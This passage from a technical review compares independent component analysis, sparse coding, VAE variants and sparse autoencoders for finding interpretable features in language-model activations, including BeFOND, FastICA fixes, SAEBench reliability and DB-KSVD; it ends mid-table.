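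The MLP result is good evidence that a stronger encoder does not necessarily produce obscure features. It does not show that GPT-2 uses those features, which is a separate worry about powerful encoders. The LCA result is harder to interpret because O'Neill and colleagues suspect poor tuning, and because LCA's solutions were much sparser than the others. Still, this was a direct test of iterative inference on a language model, and it showed no gain in interpretability.

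Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the shared encoder for several known problems, including absorption, dead atoms and splitting, where several atoms divide one feature among them. They report that these problems eased considerably when they relied less on the encoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* summarises their detailed results less favourably. Extra ISTA steps improved the reconstruction of BatchTopK SAEs but barely changed how well their features classified text. Replacing the encoder entirely made splitting worse for a TopK SAE on Gemma and left more dead atoms in an SAE on Pythia. The encoder also can't be the only cause of absorption, because in the earlier example of dogs and animals, merging the atoms lowers the penalty even if we solve for the coefficients exactly.

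### The geometry each encoder favours

The three-atom proof is a special case of a more general point about the shape of each feature's receptive field, the region of activation space where its coefficient is positive. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that for ReLU and JumpReLU encoders this region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. These encoders can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else.

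In our example, the noiseless lasso gives a3 a positive coefficient everywhere inside the quarter-plane between a1 and a2, but not on the two axes. No half-space matches this region, because any half-space that contains all of the interior also contains points on the axes.

Hindupur and colleagues describe each encoder as a projection. The encoder computes the vector of filter outputs plus biases, then replaces it with the nearest vector in an allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries. TopK also limits the vectors to at most K non-zero entries, which makes the features compete. As a result, TopK's receptive fields are unions of pyramid-shaped regions, and TopK can separate concepts by angle. But it uses the same number of features for every concept, however complex.

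They tested both limitations on synthetic clusters, each standing for a concept. In a two-dimensional test, ReLU and JumpReLU had features that picked out a linearly separable cluster with an F1 score of 1. Their scores were at most 0.5 for a cluster nearer the origin that no straight line could separate from the others. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 intrinsic dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for the more complex clusters.

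Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative encoder, SpaDE, which computes

ŝ = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w_j‖²)

Here w_j is a learned point in activation space, not a direction, and λ is a scale factor. Sparsemax replaces the list of negative squared distances with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, many of which are usually zero. SpaDE had features that matched both two-dimensional clusters perfectly. On photographs processed by DINOv2, it also had the features most specific to single classes.

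These tests define features differently than ICA does. The clusters are mutually exclusive, whereas ICA assumes that features add together. Two clusters in the same direction but at different distances from the origin count as two concepts for SpaDE, but ICA would treat them as one feature at two strengths. SpaDE's advantage is therefore more relevant to concepts that form separate clusters than to superposition. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting an encoder to the data, and do not claim it is best in general.

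### What the missing likelihood changes

The user of an SAE has to choose the size of the sparsity penalty and a rule to stop the atoms growing, among other things. Maximising a likelihood can set these from the data, as we saw for the noise level and the scales of a Laplace prior. A model with an encoder can also use a likelihood. For example, a variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that outputs a mean and a variance for each coefficient, and its training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood.

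But the usual VAE has a Gaussian prior, so with a linear dictionary and Gaussian noise its likelihood does not determine the rotation, as in PCA. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a VAE also tends to use one fixed set of atoms for all activations. When a coefficient is not needed for an activation, the VAE fills it with random noise. To keep this noise out of the reconstruction, training tends to set the matching atom to zero, which removes it for every other activation too.

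The proposed remedy, VAEase, multiplies each sampled coefficient by 1 − σ_j, where σ_j is the standard deviation from the encoder. This removes the noise from unneeded coefficients, whose σ_j is near 1, and leaves those that matter almost unchanged, because their σ_j is near 0. Different activations can therefore use different atoms without an explicit sparsity penalty.

In one test, the data came from three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, so the ideal number of active coefficients was four. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 for the three subspaces, an SAE with an L1 penalty used 10, 11 and 8, and the VAE used 13 for each. Lu and colleagues also trained the methods on 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model with d = 512:

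| | Reconstruction error | Average active coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active coefficients. Lu and colleagues suggest that its random noise smooths away poor local minima. They proved this for a simple case, an orthogonal dictionary whose atoms have fixed directions but adjustable lengths. There, VAEase has one minimum for any activation, apart from sign changes, while an SAE can have 2^d.

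This is only indirect support for overcomplete ICA. The proof covers a complete dictionary, and Lu and colleagues did not check whether the features were interpretable. Since the factor 1 − σ_j depends on x, the objective is no longer strictly a bound on the likelihood of x. The experiments show that a probabilistic objective can give sparser codes, but VAEase still has an encoder and no sparse prior.

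### Iterative inference with a likelihood bound

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) replaces both the encoder and the objective. Its method, BeFOND, assumes x = As + Gaussian noise, where the coefficients s are independent and either 0 or 1. It learns the dictionary A by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood. This is overcomplete ICA with a two-valued sparse prior, under another name. The paper tests BeFOND on a language model, an important exception because such tests have generally used synthetic data, images and sound.

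For each activation, BeFOND estimates the probability r_j that feature j is present. If the noise has variance one and π_j is the prior probability, the estimates settle where

log(r_j/(1 − r_j)) = log(π_j/(1 − π_j)) + a_jᵀx − ½‖a_j‖² − Σ_{k≠j} (a_jᵀa_k) r_k

The atoms can have any length here, since the coefficients cannot vary in strength. The final sum produces explaining away.

The paper illustrates this with rain and a sprinkler, each with a prior probability of 0.1. The activation has two entries, the wetness of the lawn and of the roof. Rain adds 2 to the lawn and 3 to the roof, while the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn only. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. Suppose the lawn reads 2. A roof reading of 1.5 is equally likely with and without rain, whereas a reading of 3 points to rain. The table compares the exact probabilities with BeFOND's iterative inference and with the best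 encoder the researchers could find that uses one projection per feature:

| | Rain, roof 1.5 | Sprinkler, roof 1.5 | Rain, roof 3 | Sprinkler, roof 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Iterative inference | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| One projection | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

The encoder's filter for the sprinkler points along about (0.94, −0.34), so it subtracts a fixed share of the roof reading from the lawn reading. This imitates explaining away when the roof is clearly wet. But the filter also subtracts that share when the roof reading is uninformative, which halves the sprinkler's probability.

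Averaged over all activations, iterative inference was 0.0085 nats from the exact posterior and the encoder was 0.0216 nats away. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.) Iterative inference is not exact because it treats the two features as independent given x, even though they are competing explanations for a wet lawn. Both errors are small, but the encoder's is about 2.5 times as large.

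This example has two atoms in two dimensions, so the encoder's error does not come from having too many features. The paper proves that, in this model, one projection cannot give the exact probability of a feature if some other atom is neither parallel nor perpendicular to the feature's own. With two features, the gradient of the log odds is a1 plus a multiple of a2 that changes with x, but the gradient of a function of one projection always has the same direction. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not TopK. One projection per feature is exact for complete ICA without noise, but it is not enough when there is noise and the atoms overlap, even if the dictionary is complete.

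BeFOND learned 4,096 atoms from synthetic data with 16,384 features in 256 dimensions. Suppression between overlapping atoms raised its score for matching true feature directions from 0.28 to 0.69. A JumpReLU SAE scored about 0.56.

BeFOND also trains the dictionary with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's probability distribution. Ordinary gradient steps average over activations, so a feature present in 1 activation in 1,000 contributes only a thousandth as much to the average update as one that is always present. Under idealised conditions, the natural gradient exactly cancels this disadvantage.

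The tests on Gemma-2-2B used layer 12, with d = 2,304 and up to 524,288 atoms. At the largest size, the results were:

| | Training tokens | Accuracy of single-feature classifiers | Score for selective changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50 million | Below 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE | 50 million | 0.774 | Below 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope SAE | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
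| Iterative baseline | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The last column measures how well one can change a single attribute in the model's output without changing others. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

BeFOND's advantage is clear for selective changes and modest for classification, and differences were smaller when classifiers could use five features. The iterative baseline also solves for the coefficients and maximises a likelihood bound, but it learns its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser, and it did worse than the SAEs. Iteration alone therefore does not explain BeFOND's success, and the learning rule probably matters a great deal.

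BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's classification score after about 6 million tokens, over 1,000 times fewer than Gemma Scope used. But the Matryoshka SAE also matched that score with 50 million tokens, so iterative inference is not needed for much of the reduction.

The theory also doesn't fully cover the method used in practice. Iterative inference is guaranteed to find the best independent approximation if all atoms have the same length and that length is less than twice the noise's standard deviation. Longer atoms can create several competing solutions. The practical version uses the result of each round as the prior for the next, so it counts the same activation several times. Its values of r_j are useful feature scores, but they are not exact probabilities under the model.

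### The price of iteration

For Gemma-2-2B with d = 2,304 and m = 16,384, an SAE encoder multiplies each activation by a matrix with dm entries, which takes about 38 million multiply-adds. Each step of ISTA or FISTA takes twice as many, so a hundred steps take about 7.5 billion. Running the language model takes roughly one multiply-add per parameter for each token, or between two and three billion. Solving for the coefficients at one layer would therefore take more computation than running the whole model.

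If we compute AᵀA once and store it, sparsity means each step only needs the columns for the active atoms. With 100 active atoms, a step takes 1.6 million multiply-adds, and a hundred steps plus the initial projections take about 200 million, only five times as many as the encoder needs. In practice the reduction is smaller, because many more atoms are usually active in the early steps. At this size AᵀA has 268 million entries and takes about a gigabyte of memory, but with 524,288 atoms it would take more than a terabyte.

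Using fewer steps also reduces computation. BeFOND used 10 steps when tested on Gemma, which together take about 20 times as much computation as an encoder pass. Its training took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK's on the same data. The ratio is lower in training because an SAE also has to compute gradients.

Scanning billions of tokens is hard to do without an encoder. For a close study of 10,000 activations, though, a solver could find all the coefficients with about 75 trillion multiply-adds, which takes seconds on a modern graphics processor. This would be worthwhile only with a good dictionary, and learning one with a solver requires running its iterations throughout training.

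## What has ICA found in language models?

Most tests of ICA on language models have used complete ICA, which needs neither a solver nor a trained encoder. The results below therefore concern dictionaries with at most d atoms, except those under the last heading.

### The first comparison with sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) compared SAE features with ICA components, PCA components, random directions and the coordinate axes of the activations (which are the neurons in layers that have them). The comparison used Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers and a residual stream of dimension d = 512, and SAEs with 1,024 atoms.

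They scored 150 features per method with an automated procedure from OpenAI, similar to the one O'Neill and colleagues later used. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each feature from five text fragments where it was strongly active. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's value at every token of ten other fragments, five with strong activity and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

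Scores vary widely from one feature to the next. The first five SAE features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. (The third responds to the letter W and to words that begin with it.)

On average, SAE features were clearly the most interpretable in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the final layer. ICA was the best of the alternatives, and the coordinate axes of the residual stream did no better than random directions.

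Cunningham and colleagues tested whether thresholds could explain why SAE features were more interpretable than ICA components. An ICA component is positive on half of the activation space, whereas an SAE feature is active only above a threshold, which might make it easier to describe. They therefore kept only the K largest ICA coefficients for each activation, with K equal to the average number of active SAE features. Thresholds accounted for only a small part of the difference. Dictionary size did not explain it either, because SAEs with fewer atoms than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones.

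However, ICA was handicapped by a lack of data. The researchers gave it only about 4 million residual-stream activations because scikit-learn's FastICA implementation was so slow, and they estimate that the SAEs had 10 to 50 times as much data. It is unclear how much ICA would have improved with more, since a complete dictionary of 512 atoms is too small to include most rare features.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that features with higher excess kurtosis tended to have higher interpretability scores. The correlation is 0.24 in the paper's text but 0.15 in its table. This result supports the idea behind ICA, and they explain it with the same central-limit argument that motivates the method.

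### Getting FastICA to converge

Liu and Han argue that researchers have underestimated ICA partly because standard software works badly on language models. When they ran FastICA on a million raw activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, it converged in only 2 of the 12 layers. FastICA normally stops when every direction has moved by less than a small tolerance since the previous round, so one oscillating direction out of 768 can prevent convergence for a whole layer. Liu and Han changed the procedure in three ways.

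Row normalisation divides each activation by its length before centring and whitening, so that the extremely long activations some tokens produce don't have too much influence on the fit. This leaves the directions of the atoms unchanged but alters the coefficients. If an activation contains a single feature at strength 3, its coefficient after normalisation is 1. Adding a second feature at strength 4, with a perpendicular atom, gives the activation a length of 5 and lowers the first coefficient to 0.6. Normalised coefficients therefore depend on one another even if the original ones were independent.

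The 95th-percentile rule accepts a layer when 95 per cent of its directions have settled, even if the rest have not. For GPT-2 Small, this allows up to 38 unsettled directions, which Liu and Han keep but mark as unstable.

If a layer fails even this test, adaptive refitting halves the number of components, from 768 to 384 and so on, until the fit passes or the number reaches 16.

The table gives the number of GPT-2 layers that passed with the full 768 components:

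| | All directions settled | At least 95 per cent settled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Normalised activations | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Together, normalisation and the looser rule also cut the total number of rounds by 21.5 per cent. The other two layers needed fewer components.

Convergence means only that the estimates have stopped changing, so the number of layers that pass the strict convergence test is a poor guide to the quality of the components. With just 1,000 activations, which are far too few to estimate 768 directions well, normalised fits passed in 9 layers, one more than with a million.

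### Heavy tails and short contexts

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of ICA directions, the atoms of public SAEs and 32,768 random directions per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In all three models, the random directions looked close to Gaussian, the SAE atoms had clearly heavier tails, and the ICA directions had the heaviest. The ICA result mainly confirms that the search worked, since FastICA looks for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are not explicitly trained to maximize kurtosis.

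To see what makes a component non-Gaussian, Liu and Han measured how much context it depends on. For each component, they collected the tokens, usually about 20, where it reached at least half its maximum strength. They then reran the model on only the last k tokens, for values of k up to 11. The component's effective receptive field is the smallest k that returns it to the 15 strongest components with the correct sign, averaged over the collected tokens.

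Early layers contain mostly components that need only a single word to respond, and later layers have more that depend on context, though every layer has a mixture. In GPT-2 Small, for example, a first-layer component that responds to the word "after" needs only that word, while one in a later layer that responds to a repeated section heading needs 7.7 tokens on average. Components with the longest contexts were often most common in the middle layers.

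Components that need less context tend to have higher kurtosis, with a rank correlation between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The "after" component has an excess kurtosis of 298, about what the formula 3/f − 3 gives for a feature present in 1 activation in 100 (f = 0.01), while the section-heading component has 23. One exception is a Qwen component for a memorised string of code, which has a kurtosis of 184 but needs more than 11 tokens of context.

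This could explain the correlation Cunningham and colleagues found between kurtosis and interpretability scores. A component that responds to one word is easier to explain from a few examples than one that depends on context, whose cause may lie far back in the text. High kurtosis may therefore partly reflect how simple a feature is. Someone who inspects the most non-Gaussian components first will find many word detectors and could overlook components that track a topic or a line of reasoning.

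### Labelling the components

Liu and Han also had people inspect the components. For each model, they drew 50 converged components at random, and an annotator tried to label the side on which each was strongest. The annotator looked at the strongest examples, proposed a label, and tested it with sentences written to activate the component or not. If the results did not fit the label, the annotator revised it.

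| Confidence in the label | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44 | 43 | 40 | 127 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| No clear label | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label. Fifty-four responded mainly to particular words, and 33 to short phrases. Others tracked broader properties, such as Turkish text, immigration policy, or a reference to one of two alternatives the text just introduced.

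One component in GPT-2 Small is labeled "gaming language". Its coefficient was 21.5, the largest of all components, on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game. On a matched sentence about waiting for guests before leaving dinner, its coefficient was 0.16, and 633 other components were stronger. This is good evidence that the component responds to a sentence's topic rather than its form.

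A second annotator then tested all 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of sentences and scored each label from 0 to 10. This annotator found 121 labels supported and the other 6 partly supported, and gave 112 a score of at least 8. Some labels became much narrower. For instance, "scientific research, citation" became the full stop after the title in a scientific reference.

These audits show that people can describe most ICA components. However, they did not include SAE features or random directions for comparison, so they cannot establish that ICA components are easier to describe than other directions. The second annotator also knew the first label, which makes agreement more likely. A stronger test would mix components from several methods and hide from annotators which method produced each one.

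Six of the eight components without a clear label had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, whereas nearly all those with high-confidence labels were well above that. The directions must be perpendicular after whitening, so those that come after the strongly non-Gaussian ones must lie in the remaining space, whether or not it contains a feature. Low kurtosis could therefore help flag components not worth labelling.

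Liu and Han also looked at how components combine, using a paragraph in which "bank" appears twice as a financial institution and twice as the edge of a river. The embedding layer has a fixed vector for each token, so all four occurrences have the same components there. In later layers, the occurrences have different mixtures of components, and no single component distinguishes the two meanings. The first river "bank", for example, has components for water, places and sitting.

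The last river "bank" still has components for finance and investment because the words "of earth holding the river in place" come after it, and the text before it mentions only counters, accounts and vaults. A component can only reflect the text up to its own token, so a label based on the whole sentence can be misleading.

### Probing and perturbation

A readable component may still have little practical use. Liu and Han applied two of the eight SAE quality tests in *SAEBench* to ICA.

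Sparse probing measures how well a few features can classify texts. To recognise world news among articles on several subjects, for example, the test averages each feature over the tokens of an article and selects the k features whose averages differ most between world news and other articles. It then trains a linear classifier on those k averages and measures its accuracy on new articles. Because ICA coefficients can be negative, Liu and Han split each into a positive and a negative part so that the classifier could use either part.

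The comparison covered eight data sets and two layers from each of the three models. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently more accurate than PCA and ITDA, a form of sparse coding that needs little training. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ICA also did better than Matryoshka SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries, so its strong result is not just due to having fewer features to choose from.

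ICA differs from PCA mainly in the rotation that ICA applies after whitening. ICA's better performance therefore suggests that this rotation concentrates the information about a concept in fewer coefficients, as we would expect if the rotation lines up with features.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether one concept can be removed without disturbing others. It trains a classifier for each class, then finds the N features most closely tied to one class, sets them to zero and rebuilds the activation. The score is the drop in accuracy of that class's classifier minus the average drop for the other classifiers.

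ICA scored higher than the public SAEs in all three models when N was small or moderate. Removing a few components had a large effect on the target class and comparatively little effect on the others. At larger N, the SAEs matched ICA and in some cases scored higher.

Some of this follows from dictionary size. ICA on GPT-2 Small has at most 1,536 one-sided features, so removing 500 means removing at least 32 per cent of them, which makes damage to other classes hard to avoid. In an SAE with 16,384 atoms, 500 features are only 3 per cent. But when a method describes an activation with fewer features, each feature tends to account for more of it, which favours ICA when N is small. Comparing the methods at equal damage to the target class would be fairer than comparing them at equal N.

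### How far to trust the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines SAEBench in three ways and recommends that researchers stop using TPP.

Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. With N = 50, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin also tracked SAEs through training. When N was 50 or more, TPP scores fell as training went on, so an almost untrained SAE would score higher than a finished one.

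The third check used synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their atoms matched the true features. These are the rank correlations, for features that the SAEs were large enough to learn:

| Test | Fewest features | Middle setting | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
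| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

At N = 10, the TPP score was unrelated to the quality of the dictionary. At N = 500 the two were correlated, but the correlation was even higher (0.71) for rarer features that the SAEs were too small to learn, which should not happen if the score measures what the SAE has learned. TPP is therefore least informative at the small N where ICA did best, and untrustworthy at the large N where SAEs caught up. This makes Liu and Han's TPP results weak evidence for either method. They cite the audit and advise against relying on TPP alone.

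Sparse probing was much more reliable. Two scores have to differ by about 0.035 for a reliable comparison when the probe uses one feature, and by about 0.012 when it uses five. Chanin found that a newer version of the test, with 113 data sets, was even more precise.

But dictionaries that differ a great deal in quality can have similar sparse probing scores. With 16 features, probes on nearly every SAE in the synthetic test detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although the average cosine between learned atoms and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. ICA's good scores therefore do not show that its directions are as close to the true features as an SAE's. Chanin's audit also covered only SAEs, and a test that ranks SAEs correctly may not compare them fairly with ICA. ICA's consistent lead over PCA is easier to interpret, because the two methods have the same kind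 of coefficients.

### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

For each ICA atom, Liu and Han looked for the SAE atom in the same layer with the largest absolute cosine. Most components had a moderately similar neighbour, and this was true at every depth. In the 50 audited components per model, the lowest, median and highest values were:

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
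| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

Some similarity would occur by chance because an SAE has many atoms. Among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. The median values are far above this, so the two methods pick up related structure. But a cosine of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65°, which is too wide to call the two directions the same feature. A complete dictionary has to describe all the activations with at most d atoms, so an ICA atom may often blend several SAE atoms.

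Consistent with this, Liu and Han found that in each model's lowest example, the nearest SAE feature was inactive on the token where the ICA component was strongest. It was active in the median and highest examples, although in one case 32 other SAE features were stronger.

Comparing the two methods can also expose poor labels. Liu and Han labelled one component of Gemma 2 2B "female-centered narrative". It has a cosine of 0.73 with an SAE feature that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, describes as encouragement and positive affirmations. The SAE feature's activation reached 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's passions, 77.0 when the sentence was about a man, and 40.75 on a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games. Liu and Han conclude that their label fits better than Neuronpedia's. Their label also seems incomplete, because changing the person's sex lowered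 the activation less than changing the hobbies did.

The two methods also differ in how coefficients change along a sentence. In a sentence about depositing a cheque, the strongest SAE features mostly peaked at one or two tokens. Several ICA components stayed active over a longer stretch, including one for finance that responded to "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Liu and Han see ICA components as compact summaries of context and SAE features as more local events.

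The encoders may cause part of this contrast. An ICA coefficient is a projection of the activation, so it changes gradually as the activation does, whereas an SAE sets weak responses to zero. SAE features also compete to reconstruct the activation during training, which encourages separate features for "deposit" and "withdraw" where ICA has only enough components for one. Applying the same threshold to both sets of coefficients would show how much of the difference comes from the directions.

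### Word embeddings and images

Later work extended Timo Honkela's early results on word vectors, also called word embeddings. In 2023 Hiroaki Yamagiwa and colleagues found interpretable axes in embeddings of both words and images. Liu and Han applied their own procedure to the embedding layers of their three models. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" share a component for royalty, and "queen" also has a strong component for women. The corresponding male component is not among the five strongest for "king", an asymmetry that is missing from the familiar description of the two words as differing by a single step from male to female.

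*Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida et al., 2026) extends complete ICA to models that process images as well as text. These models turn an image into a few hundred visual tokens, which pass through the same layers as words. Researchers often interpret these tokens by finding the words their activations resemble, but a property like "upper left corner" may not match any single word.

Kitano and colleagues ran 740 photographs through Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B and extracted 740 components per layer. They counted a component as object-selective if more than half of its 100 strongest tokens showed the same kind of object, and as position-selective if those tokens lay close together in the image. They found components for broccoli, zebras and particular corners of the image, and a few for colours. Object components were common in the early layers of all three models and rarer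 in the middle layers. They became more common again in the late layers of Gemma and LLaVA but not of Qwen, where position components increased instead.

This supports the use of ICA for properties without an obvious name. The counts of object components need some caution, however, because the 100 tokens that the criterion requires can all come from one photograph. Each photograph has over 250 tokens, so a component that responds to one picture full of zebras would count as a zebra component. For Qwen, the trends across layers were similar for five random seeds, although individual components could change. Kitano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use any of these directions.

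### More atoms than dimensions

No one appears to have published work fitting overcomplete ICA, under that name and with an explicit sparse prior, to neural network activations. The closest method in substance is BeFOND, which uses a two-valued prior and a bound on the likelihood. The next closest is sparse coding, which Yun and colleagues, O'Neill and colleagues, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues each applied to language models.

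*Beyond SAEs* (2026), the most recent work of this kind, uses sparse coding to look for concepts that recur across training runs with different random starts. Its language-model dictionaries have 4, 8 and 16 times as many atoms as dimensions, with about 32, 64 and 128 active at a time. It scores them on the 113 classification tasks that Chanin found most reliable. Agreement between runs is a useful test for any method meant to recover a network's own features, including overcomplete ICA.

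Liu and Han suggest overcomplete ICA as a natural next step and cite Podosinnikova and colleagues' OverICA as one candidate. This will probably be difficult, because even for complete ICA, they had to normalise the activations and loosen FastICA's stopping rule at d = 768. Normalisation would also keep a few very long activations from dominating OverICA's exponential weights, but it breaks the independence that OverICA relies on.

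ICA Lens' *Future projects* page proposes getting around the limit of d components without a new algorithm, by fitting complete ICA separately to different kinds of text and pooling the results. Liu has already released fits for Qwen 3.5 2B on general text and on chats, so someone could try this now.

Pooling would give a larger list of candidate atoms but would not determine their coefficients. Each complete dictionary already reconstructs the whole activation, so adding the reconstructions from two of them gives twice the activation. Dividing the activation among the pooled atoms would again require a sparse prior and a solver such as FISTA. One would also have to remove near-duplicate atoms first, because many features will appear in both kinds of text.

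## How do other dictionaries and plain neurons compare with sparse autoencoders?

There is little direct evidence about overcomplete ICA on language models, so the best indication of how well it might work comes from classical dictionary learning. It uses the same equation, x = As + noise, and solves for the coefficients of each activation. Researchers at Anthropic tried such methods in 2023 and decided against them.

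### Why Anthropic chose sparse autoencoders

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wanted to split the activity of a one-layer transformer's 512 neurons into a larger number of features, up to 131,072 in the biggest run. After testing several classical methods, they chose a sparse autoencoder, which they called a weak dictionary learning algorithm.

One was scale. They trained on 8 billion activations, far more than existing implementations of the classical methods could handle, and found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret.

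The other was a worry that iterative methods might be "too strong". Finding the sparsest exact description of an activation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm, and certainly no neural network, solves every case in polynomial time. A good solver might therefore find features in an activation that the network itself can't recover. An SAE's encoder has almost the same form as the network's own neurons, which each take one projection and apply a nonlinearity, so it should be about as good at recovering features as the network is.

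The three-atom example shows how this could happen. A neuron in the next layer has the same limit as an SAE encoder. When the third feature is weak compared with the strongest values of the other two, the neuron can't isolate it, but the lasso still finds it.

### K-SVD, step by step

The best-known classical method is K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006. It alternates between two steps to minimise the squared reconstruction error, with atoms of length one and at most k non-zero coefficients per activation. It has no stated prior, but the limit on active atoms acts much like the prior behind TopK.

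The first step computes the coefficients with the dictionary fixed. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, use matching pursuit for this, which is a greedy search:

1. Start with the residual r = x and all coefficients at zero.
2. Find the atom with the largest dot product with r.
3. Add that dot product to the atom's coefficient and subtract the atom's contribution from r.
4. Repeat until k atoms are in use.

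For our activation (1.2, 1.6), matching pursuit picks a3 with coefficient 2 and stops. But if the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1) and its dot products with the three features are 1, 1 and 1.4. Matching pursuit again picks a3, then adds 0.16 of a1, and with k = 2 it stops at (0.16, 0, 1.4). The true coefficients are (1, 1, 0). It therefore falls well short of always finding the true features, and L1 minimisation made nearly the same mistake earlier.

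The second step updates the atoms one at a time. To update atom j, we take all the activations that use it and subtract the contributions of every other atom. If the model is right, each remainder is a multiple of atom j plus some error. We make the remainders the columns of a matrix E_j and compute its singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the direction whose multiples best fit the columns. The direction becomes the new atom, and the multiples become its new coefficients. Coefficients that were zero stay at zero.

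Olshausen and Field's rule moves each atom a small distance along the residual, whereas K-SVD solves directly for the best atom with everything else held fixed, so it has no step size to tune. The Stanford AI Lab describes K-SVD as a generalisation of k-means clustering, which also alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the clusters. Unlike k-means, K-SVD assigns each activation to several atoms at once.

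### From 30 days to eight minutes

Earlier versions of K-SVD handled hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. Valentin and colleagues needed to handle thousands of dimensions and millions of samples, so they changed each part of the algorithm.

For matching pursuit, they compute AᵀA once and store it. When the search picks atom j with dot product c, the new dot products are

Aᵀ(r − c a_j) = Aᵀr − c Aᵀa_j

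and Aᵀa_j is a column of the stored matrix. Each pick then needs only a search for the largest entry and a subtraction, and encoding an activation typically takes less than a millisecond.

Atom updates are harder to speed up because each one depends on the one before. DB-KSVD updates a batch of atoms in parallel, one per processor thread, with every thread using the same copy of the dictionary until the results are shared. This is no longer exactly K-SVD, but it hardly slowed convergence. Each thread also computes only the leading eigenvector of E_jE_jᵀ instead of a full SVD. This matrix is d × d no matter how many activations use the atom.

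The second kind of batching, which explains the name "double-batch", applies to the data. Each round uses 65,536 activations instead of the whole collection.

A full run with 4,096 atoms and 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, using 20 active atoms per activation, took about eight minutes. Valentin and colleagues estimate that plain K-SVD would have needed more than 30 days. The speed depends heavily on the settings. On a machine without a graphics processor, one batch took 5.5 seconds with 20 active atoms but 338 seconds with 80, so 40 batches at the higher setting would take nearly four hours.

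This answers the objection about scale for dictionaries of moderate size. Valentin and colleagues used 2.6 million activations, about 3,000 times fewer than Bricken and colleagues, and saw no improvement from adding more. But their largest dictionary had only 16,384 atoms. They cite a theoretical result that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the square of the number of atoms, m, assuming that active coefficients are Gaussian. If 2.6 million activations are just enough for 4,096 atoms, then 131,072 atoms would need about 2.7 billion. The matrix AᵀA also has m² entries. Nobody has shown that K-SVD can learn the millions of atoms in the largest SAEs.

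### How DB-KSVD scores

Valentin and colleagues compared their DB-KSVD dictionaries with public SAEs on six of the SAEBench tests. On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD did better than the standard ReLU SAE on everything except automated interpretability and one setting of sparse probing. It was also generally competitive with newer SAEs, except on automated interpretability. Results for 16,384 atoms and for Pythia-160M were similar.

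They also tested it on images, using 1.3 million photographs and DINOv2. With 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and 32 active atoms per image, the scores were:

| | DB-KSVD | SAE |
|---|---|---|
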